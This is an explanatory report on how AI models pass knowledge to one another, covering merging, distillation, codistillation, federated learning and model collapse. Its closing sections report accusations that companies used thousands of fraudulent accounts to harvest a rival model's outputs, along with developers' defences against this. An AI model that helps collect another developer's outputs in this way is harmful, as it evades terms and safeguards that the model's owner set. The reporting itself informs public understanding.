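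The 74% makes merging look better than it should, because two of JD.com's specialists had first learned from data covering many subjects. One of them scored 68.4 on its own, which was higher than the merge of all five. But the comparison does show that specialists can still be merged after two stages of training. How well they merge probably depends on how far and in what direction their weights moved, which the type of training doesn't determine. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that supports this: training specialists for too long makes them merge worse, because they memorise difficult examples that the merge then loses.

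### When the student and teacher no longer match

None of these studies combined specialists from different bases, so their high recovery rates don't show what distillation can achieve between unrelated models. The Kuaishou study gained about 20 percentage points by starting the student from merged weights, which unrelated models can't supply. Without that start, distillation still recovered 71.4%, but the teachers shared the student's starting weights, architecture and tokenizer. Liang and colleagues leave teachers with other architectures to future work, and Chang and colleagues note that the student would have to be prepared differently for such teachers.

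Another experiment by Xie and colleagues removes part of this advantage. They replaced the teachers of Qwen3-1.7B with specialists made from Qwen3-8B, which can't be merged with it in the ordinary way because they have a different number of weights. In the agent setting, the recovery rate of on-policy distillation fell from 96.8% to 73.3%. The two rates aren't perfectly comparable, because each is a share of different teachers' gains. The models also came from one family and used the same tokenizer, so the mismatch was much smaller than it would be between models from rival developers.

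Fine-tuning on the larger specialists' text still recovered 99.3% of their gains, but the student's average score on tests outside the specialists' subjects fell by 14.8 points, compared with 5.4 when its teachers were its own size. On-policy distillation from the larger specialists lowered that average by only 3.3 points. Without a shared base, the student either learned less of the new skills or lost much more of what it already knew.

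## How does distillation compare with weight sharing and human teaching in speed and cost?

Distillation takes billions of times more computation than averaging two models' weights, because the student has to do the learning again. It is still far faster than human teaching. A large student can train on a billion tokens in a few hours, and its operator can then copy the trained model to any number of machines. Counting the bits that pass between teacher and student is a poor way to make either comparison, since most of the bits in a file of weights or a full list of probabilities carry little knowledge.

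### A hundred bits against a trillion

Hinton often quantifies the advantage of sharing weights. In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said that people can share only about 100 bits per sentence, while copies of a model with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits when they average what they have learned. In the 2026 interview that CEOInterviews excerpted, he put the models' figure at about a trillion bits, equal to ten billion sentences at 100 bits each.

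Hinton's ratio changes from talk to talk. The University of Bristol abstract gives "millions of times". Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture in Hobart, compares a billion bits with 100, a factor of ten million. Stellar Moments' summary of his Queen's University lecture, given later the same month, gives "billions of times". These figures illustrate scale, and the argument doesn't depend on which is right.

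The figure for people is easier to check. The Queen's summary puts speech at about 6 bits a word, so a 100-bit sentence has about 17 words. Digital Watch gives Hinton's speaking speed as 175 words a minute, so he conveys about 18 bits a second.

In the interview published as Sana Labs' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton described how people share knowledge. One person produces sentences, and another works out how to change their own connection strengths so that they would have said the same thing. "That's called distillation," he said, and he called it very inefficient.

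One objection is that AI's advantage over people in sharing knowledge would exist only among copies and close relatives of one model. Unrelated models can't usefully average their weights, so they have to distil, and Hinton himself says distillation is what makes people slow to share knowledge. Two rival companies' systems would then have no advantage over two professors.

According to the Queen's summary, Hinton said that distillation between digital models transfers far more information than human teaching does, because the teacher model gives a probability for each of 32,000 possible next tokens instead of a single answer.

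### Counting the bits

Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits. The whole file is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. Suppose its vocabulary has 150,000 tokens. Picking one of them conveys at most

log₂(150,000) ≈ 17 bits,

so a billion tokens of text carry at most 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits, about a thousandth of the weight file. If the teacher instead sends its probability for every token in the vocabulary, at 16 bits each, one position in the text comes to 2.4 million bits.

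| What the teacher sends | Bits | Amount that matches the weight file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One spoken sentence | 100 | 160 billion sentences |
| One token of text | 17 at most | 930 billion tokens |
| The 128 likeliest tokens, with probabilities | 4,200 | 3.8 billion tokens |
| All 150,000 probabilities | 2.4 million | 7 million tokens |

Seven million tokens is roughly fifty novels. By this count, distillation with full probabilities looks almost as good as exchanging weights, while distillation from text looks hopeless. The row for text even overstates the information in a token, which would be 17 bits only if all 150,000 tokens were equally likely. Real text is much more predictable. A token carries about 4.5 bits, using Hinton's figure of 6 bits per word and three-quarters of a word per token.

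### Why more bits needn't mean more knowledge

The table's last two rows show that the bit count is misleading, because nearly all of the 2.4 million bits are of almost no use to a student. Keeping only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens discards 99.8% of the bits at the sizes used here, but in the *CSD* experiment described earlier, it lowered the student's average score by only 0.74%.

Hinton once wrote, in a talk abstract quoted in FastML's *Geoff Hinton's Dark Knowledge*, that most of the knowledge in a group of networks lies in the relative probabilities of extremely improbable wrong answers. That may be right for image classifiers trained at a high temperature, but the *CSD* result suggests that it isn't true of a language model's whole vocabulary.

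Probabilities are still worth having for the likelier tokens. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.7. A student that sees only sampled text needs about

0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01² = 2,100

samples from that same position to estimate the figure with a standard error of 0.01. A soft label supplies it at once.

A file of weights also takes up more space than the information it holds. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training it on random data, which has no patterns, so the model can improve only by memorising. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

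Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a figure of about 2 bits per weight, which Allen-Zhu and Li derived from made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) had transformers memorise random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per weight, though capacity again grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) is especially relevant to pooling because an adapter holds only what fine-tuning added. Adapters on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights stored at least 2 bits per adapter weight. The true capacity may be higher, since training was short and the measure excludes partly learned sequences. In some runs on a smaller Qwen model, training cut the number of bits needed to describe a new random sequence from 1,068 to about 840. The measured storage was still zero, because a training sequence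 counts only once its description falls below 704 bits.

These capacities vary with the model and the task, and the largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion weights, compared with Hinton's trillion. If the figures hold at that larger size, a trillion weights store between 0.8 and 3.6 trillion bits, which is 5% to 23% of the file and not far from the trillion bits Hinton mentioned.

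Even this overstates how much information one exchange of weights conveys. Suppose one copy of the model trains on a million tokens of new text, which contain at most 1.7 × 10⁷ bits. The resulting change to its weights takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, but depends only on the text and the starting weights. The other copies already have the starting weights, so they could calculate the same change if they were sent the text, which takes up almost a million times fewer bits.

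So the weight change contains no more new knowledge than the text did. The advantage of sharing weights is that the other copies don't have to repeat the computation of learning from the text. A comparison with distillation should therefore measure how much computation each method needs rather than how many bits it sends.

### What each method costs to run

Averaging two related models takes one addition and one multiplication per weight, or 2 × 10¹² operations for a trillion weights. The usual estimate for training is

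operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Backpropagation roughly triples the work, to about 6 operations per weight. Writing or scoring a token needs only the first two. The table applies these counts to a teacher and a student with a trillion weights each and a billion tokens of text.

| Step | Operations |
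| --- | --- |
| Average two related models | 2 × 10¹² |
| Teacher writes the text | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Student trains on it | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Off-policy distillation, total | 8 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation, total (student writes, teacher scores, student trains) | 10 × 10²¹ |

Distillation here needs four to five billion times as many operations as merging. The gap is smaller for models that use only some of their weights for each token, because the formula includes only the active weights. If a tenth of the weights are active, distillation needs a tenth as many operations, which is still hundreds of millions of times as many as merging.

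Distillation looks less forbidding when measured in hours. Suppose the developer has 1,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training the student would take a little over four hours. Writing the text would take less than an hour and a half at the same rate, but a model writes each answer one token at a time, which uses the chips inefficiently. At a tenth of that rate, the writing would take 14 hours. This inefficiency helps explain why Xie and colleagues measured a much larger gap in GPU-hours between on-policy distillation and fine-tuning than these totals suggest, although their fine-tuning figure also left out the time spent writing the text.

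Distilling a narrower skill can take very little computation. Hu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 920 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to competition problems. If those solutions were about as long as the student's own later answers, they totaled about 13 million tokens. One pass through them takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or less than two hours on one chip of the kind just described.

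Those 13 million tokens carried at most 2.2 × 10⁸ bits, less than 1/2,000 the size of the student's weight file, but training on them more than tripled the student's score on the 2024 AIME. The effect of a message depends on what the receiver already knows, which is another reason not to measure teaching in bits.

Sharing weights also has drawbacks. Each copy must still train on its own portion of the data, so a thousand copies finish sooner than one but don't reduce the total computation. The copies must also communicate constantly. In the Sana Labs interview, Hinton described copies that each do "a tiny bit of learning" before sharing their weights again. At 100 billion bits a second, one two-terabyte exchange takes 160 seconds, and a thousand exchanges take 44 hours. Sending a billion tokens of text at the same speed would take a fifth of a second.

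### What a human teacher can't do

A billion tokens is about 750 million words. At 175 words a minute, Hinton would have to talk nonstop for more than eight years to say them all, while the student in the example trains on them in four hours. People also learn from what others say and write, so the difference is one of degree, though a very large one.

Distillation and human teaching also differ only in degree in how many answers they can produce in parallel. A developer can run a thousand copies of the teacher model and collect a thousand answers at once. A thousand human teachers could do the same, but someone would have to train them all first.

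On-policy distillation resembles private tuition, because the teacher responds to the student's own work. In Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says research shows that a child with a private tutor learns about twice as fast as one in a classroom. Distillation differs from tutoring in degree, because the student gets much more feedback. A tutor might write twenty comments on a long piece of work, while a teacher model scores every token of a 14,000-token answer in one pass and can do this for every answer the student writes.

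Models can routinely list the probability of each of 150,000 possible tokens at every point in a sentence. A human teacher can tell a pupil that she hesitated between two answers, but she can't give such a list. Having the full probabilities matters less than one would expect from the 2.4 million bits, and it helps an unrelated student model only if the developer can reconcile the two tokenizers and the teacher model's operator reveals the probabilities.

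The most important difference in kind from human teaching is that the operator can copy the trained student. Every reader of a textbook has to learn its contents, but once one model has been trained, its operator can install the same weights on a million machines without further training. Spread over a million copies, the 8 × 10²¹ operations in the example come to 8 × 10¹⁵ per copy, or about 20 seconds of work for one chip.

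The objection wrongly treats each AI system as an individual that must be taught separately, like a person. Two companies' models need distillation, the slow route, only once for each body of knowledge. What the student learned then spreads among its own copies as weights, which is the fast route that Hinton describes. The claim that AI systems spread what they learn faster than people do therefore doesn't depend on merging unrelated models.

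### How much of the objection survives

The objection is right about the channel itself when the teacher's operator provides only text, which is common. The student then receives sentences, as a person would, without probabilities or scores. The remaining advantages over human teaching are volume, parallel writing and copying.

People may also learn more from each sentence than models do. Hinton told Valence's audience that "we still learn better from limited data", and that nobody quite knows how. Someone who hears once that a colleague has moved to Lisbon will often remember it, while a model may need to see a fact many times during training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. A comparison that counts only the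 words delivered therefore overstates how well machines do.

The objection is strongest when there is a lot to pass on. Averaging weights takes the same amount of computation whether the copies have learned one new fact or a billion, while the computation needed for distillation grows with the amount of text. Suppose a teacher had to pass on 2 trillion bits, enough to fill a trillion weights at 2 bits each. At 6 bits a word with no repetition, that would take about 440 billion tokens of text. One training pass over the text would take 10,000 chips about eight days, and 100 passes would take about two years. Two copies of one model could exchange weight changes in under three minutes.

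This seriously weakens the lossless claim, which requires the other systems to receive everything at once, but it weakens the comparison with people much less. A person speaking at Hinton's pace would need about 3,600 years to say the same words once, and would teach only those who listened and remembered.

Delay matters too, even for smaller amounts. Copies that average their weights every few minutes stay almost up to date with one another. In the billion-token example, the student finishes most of a day after the teacher starts writing, and by then the teacher may have learned something else. That is still much faster than in a human profession, where a new method can take years to reach most of the people who could use it.

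## Can many different models, including rivals, keep pooling what they learn?

Different models can keep teaching one another by exchanging predictions, and small experiments since 2018 have shown groups of two to ten doing it. There is much less evidence for large, unrelated language models. Models can lose rare knowledge over repeated rounds unless developers keep the original data, and the computation required rises quickly if every model teaches every other. Between rival companies, the main obstacle is getting permission. US developers say that Chinese companies have trained on their models' outputs without permission, but that would be one-way copying rather than pooling.

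### Two models that train each other

An early demonstration came from Google, and Hinton was one of its authors. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), in *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, described "codistillation", in which models with the same architecture but different starting weights learn from one another while they are all still training:

1. Each model first trains alone, because its early predictions are too poor to help the others.
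2. The models exchange checkpoints, which are saved copies of their weights, and use them only to calculate one another's predictions.
3. Each model then trains on the data and on the other models' average prediction at the same time.
4. From time to time, the models load fresher checkpoints.

If f_i is model i's prediction and y is the correct answer, the loss for model i in a group of n is

φ(y, f_i) + ψ(average of the other n − 1 predictions, f_i),

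where φ is the ordinary loss and ψ measures disagreement with the other models.

Nobody averages the weights in the checkpoints, because the networks' units may be in different orders.

Anil and colleagues compared codistillation with weight sharing by training a language model on text from the web. With weight sharing, adding processors reduced the number of training steps needed, up to 128 processors. Doubling the number to 256 brought no further improvement and made each step slower. To test codistillation, they divided the 256 processors into two groups, which shared weight changes internally but only predictions with each other. Together the two groups used twice the hardware of a single 128-processor group, but they matched its best error in half as many steps and then reached a lower one.

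A further test showed that the groups were pooling knowledge. Codistillation did only slightly better than a single group when both groups trained on the same text, but much better when they trained on different text. Each group must therefore have learned something from text that only the other had trained on.

The models also learned well from each other's predictions when these came from checkpoints 50 updates old, and longer delays did only slight harm, whereas out-of-date weight changes can disrupt training badly. This tolerance for delay would help a group of models run by separate organisations. But these experiments codistilled pairs of models with identical designs, and *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) reports mixed results with more than two.

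### Ten designs and a shared set of questions

Federated learning lets several organisations or devices train together without handing over their data. The original method averages the participants' weights, so they all have to use the same architecture. *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019) removed that requirement. Ten participants each had an image network of a different design and a small private set of labelled pictures, and all had access to a large public set.

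1. Each participant trains its network on the public pictures and then on its private ones.
2. Each network scores the same 5,000 public pictures, chosen at random for that round, and the participant sends the scores to a server.
3. The server averages the scores: f̃(x) = (f₁(x) + … + f₁₀(x)) / 10.
4. Each participant trains its network to match the averages.
5. Each participant trains again on its private pictures, and the cycle returns to step 2.

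In one test, each participant's private pictures showed only one member of each broad category. If a participant's only large carnivores were wolves, for example, its network still had to classify lions as large carnivores. The public pictures included cats and trucks but no lions, so anything the other networks had learned about lions could reach it only through their scores on pictures of other things.

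Across the tests, pooling raised accuracy by an average of 20% over what the participants achieved alone. The networks usually finished only a few percent below the accuracy they would have reached if everyone had shared their private pictures. The networks had different numbers of weights, so ordinary weight averaging couldn't be used as a comparison. The amount of data that participants sent didn't depend on the size of their networks.

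FedDF, introduced in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (2020), combines weight averaging with distillation. *Training Heterogeneous Client Models using Knowledge Distillation in Serverless Federated Learning* (2024) describes the procedure. The server averages the weights of all models that share an architecture, producing one student per architecture. It then trains every student to match the predictions of all the participants' models on public data, which needs no labels, and returns each student to the participants who use that architecture.

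FedDF worked reasonably well with only 1% of the available public pictures, but its accuracy dropped abruptly when the public data was very unlike the data in the task. *Personalized Federated Learning for Intelligent IoT Applications* (2020) points out that some shared data is unavoidable, because two models' outputs are comparable only if they come from the same inputs. Rival companies that wanted to pool what their models had learned this way would have to agree on a set of prompts, and the prompts would determine which knowledge they exchanged.

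Averaging predictions also dilutes expertise. Suppose one model in ten can recognise a lynx and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, while the other nine give it 0.05. The average is 0.135. The nine would learn a little by matching this average, but the expert would lose most of its ability. FedMD's fifth step lets the expert relearn from its private pictures. FuseLLM avoided the problem by copying whichever model predicted a passage best, which works only when the developer already has the right answer.

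### What language models have added

In most of the 2025 and 2026 language-model research described earlier, one student learned from several teachers, and only once. *FedMKT* (2024) came closer to mutual teaching. A large model on a server and smaller models held by other organisations exchange predictions, and a matching step handles the differences between their tokenizers. Each side learns selectively from the other, so that a weaker model does less damage to a stronger one.

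In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) made a group of models from one base. Over repeated rounds, they had the models answer and criticise one another, then trained each on different parts of the resulting text. The group kept improving for more rounds than a single model trained on its own answers, and its reasoning stayed more varied. But these models were all related, and neither experiment put several large models from different developers through a long series of exchanges, so the evidence for continual pooling among such models is still indirect.

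### Everyone teaches everyone, or one model learns from all

Having each of n models teach all the others takes n(n − 1) transfers, which is 6 for three models, 90 for ten and 9,900 for a hundred. The alternative is a hub, a single student that learns from all n. The hub can then teach the others, or copies of it can replace them.

The arrangements also differ in how many times knowledge passes from one model to the next. The table is for ten models and assumes, for illustration, that each pass keeps 80% of the teacher's knowledge.

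| Arrangement | Transfers | Longest route | Share left after the longest route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every model teaches every other | 90 | 1 pass | 80% |
| Ring, in which each model teaches the next for nine rounds | 90 | 9 passes | 13% |
| Hub learns from all ten, then teaches them | 20 | 2 passes | 64% |
| Hub learns from all ten, then replaces them | 10 | 1 pass | 80% |

The teaching hub reduces the number of transfers, but not the amount of text each model must train on, unless the hub can condense the material. If each of the ten models has a billion tokens of new material, the hub must pass on nine billion tokens to each, as much as they would train on if every model taught every other directly. The hub mainly simplifies the arrangements, because each owner deals with one partner instead of nine.

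Replacing the models does save computation. With trillion-weight models and the 1,000 chips from the earlier example, the hub would train on all ten billion tokens in about 42 hours, while all-to-all teaching would take about 16 days. All ten owners would then have copies of the same model, so they could also share weights.

But the ten models would have become one, with the same blind spots everywhere, and nine or ten companies would have given up their own designs. Many developers now do this with their own specialist models, but rivals have little reason to. Anil and colleagues suspected that having every model teach every other might also make the models too similar too quickly, and suggested trying a ring, in which each model learns only from its neighbors.

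### What wears away over many rounds

A model can forget old skills as it learns new ones. Li and Wang found that a network's accuracy sometimes fell after one round and then recovered within the next couple of rounds. To avoid these dips, they recommended training for less time on the private pictures in each round and using larger batches of public pictures when matching the averages. GLM-5's developers dealt with forgetting by using an earlier version of the model as a teacher.

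Rare knowledge can also disappear by chance. Suppose that a fact appears in one document in 100,000, and that each model writes 100,000 documents to train its successor. Even if the model reproduces every fact at exactly the right rate, the chance that it never mentions this one is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 37%.

The successor can't learn a fact that its training text leaves out, so that fact is lost permanently. Facts that survive may appear two or three times by luck, which protects them for a while, but about 84% of such facts would be gone after ten generations.

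Knowledge is unlikely to be lost when many models share it. If ten models know the fact and each writes 100,000 documents, the chance that none of them mentions it is about 0.005%. A discovery that only one model has made is more likely to be lost, although passing on new discoveries is the main purpose of pooling.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write the training text for the next model, and repeated the process. The later models wrote worse and less varied text, a decline the researchers called "model collapse". Unusual material disappears first, and the output eventually bears little resemblance to the original data. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was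 much smaller when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers don't normally throw away their old data. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data each time made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation's text joined the existing data instead, the error could never exceed

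1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its level in the first generation. The terms shrink because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. Experiments with language models and image models also found that accumulating data avoided collapse.

That answers the most alarming version of the result, but researchers still disagree about milder ones. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found in a theoretical setting that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) replied that researchers were using several incompatible definitions of collapse, and that many of the worst forecasts assumed unrealistic conditions.

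Both the early experiments and the theory mostly left out the checking that developers do. A program that tests answers to mathematics problems brings in information from outside the models, so a group that pools checked solutions is partly protected from its members' errors. It has less protection in history or law. Keeping the original data also doesn't preserve what models discover later. To preserve those discoveries, developers would have to keep the text or experimental results in which each one first appeared.

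### Learning from a rival without permission

Closed developers keep their weights secret but sell their models' outputs, which are all that basic distillation needs. Their terms of use commonly forbid customers to train competing models on these outputs, and many developers also try to limit distillation by showing a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaking its terms of service. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

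In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, which Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts at 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts in about six weeks. Alibaba didn't respond when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked for comment, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

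Anthropic's September report gave even larger counts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. The counts cover periods of different lengths, so the last column converts them to a daily rate.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Per day, about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
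| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

On 8 September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory about distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless the next day. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

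Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, so the ministry's argument doesn't address the complaint about permission. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the public can't check how it attributed the accounts to them.

The counts also don't measure how much any model gained. The figure for Alibaba is nearly 190 times the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to teach R1's students, so there would have been plenty of material. But a single exchange may be only one step in a long task, and nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the exchanges they used for training.

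This uncertainty was central to a dispute in July. Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence of this for Moonshot's Kimi K3, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

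ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned his researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan (2026), *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If the report is accurate, he thought distillation would have helped, but his decision doesn't show how much.

One detail from February suggests that an unauthorised student might follow its teacher closely. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign it attributed to MiniMax, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours. A rival would still have to train its student on the outputs, but it could start collecting examples of a new skill soon after release.

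### How much can a developer withhold?

Hiding a teacher model's reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language news report by 许, describes Anthropic's own test with Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher. A student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, compared with 71.8% for a student trained on summaries.

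In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. If exchanges fell in the same proportion, Alibaba's 151 million would drop to between 1.5 and 15 million, which is still a lot. The upper figure is close to the total for all three companies in the February statement.

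These defences also cost companies revenue. According to 许's report, Anthropic said it had turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, and it urged other developers to adopt similar measures because distillers could otherwise move to less protected models. If several companies' models share a skill, distillers could therefore copy it from whichever model is least protected.

Even when unauthorised distillation succeeds, the teacher's developer learns nothing from the student, and it tries to stop the distillation when it finds out. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a closed developer can run it, read its full reasoning and calculate every probability, subject to its licence. The open model's developer, however, gets only what the closed developer chooses to sell. Continual pooling in both directions would need an agreement between the companies, or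 two developers that both publish their weights.

### How quickly do skills spread anyway?

The gap between open and closed models roughly shows how fast abilities spread through the industry by every route. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into an index of ability, found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

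How far behind open models appear depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimate may understate the lag.

None of these estimates isolates the effect of distillation. Open developers also do their own research, read published papers and hire people who have worked elsewhere, and any of these could shorten the gap. Two models can also get similar overall scores without having the same knowledge. An open model might match last summer's best closed model in mathematics without having learned anything the closed model discovered. An average lag of four months is therefore weak evidence about pooling, though it suggests that a company's lead in general ability is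 usually short, whether or not its rivals learn from its outputs.
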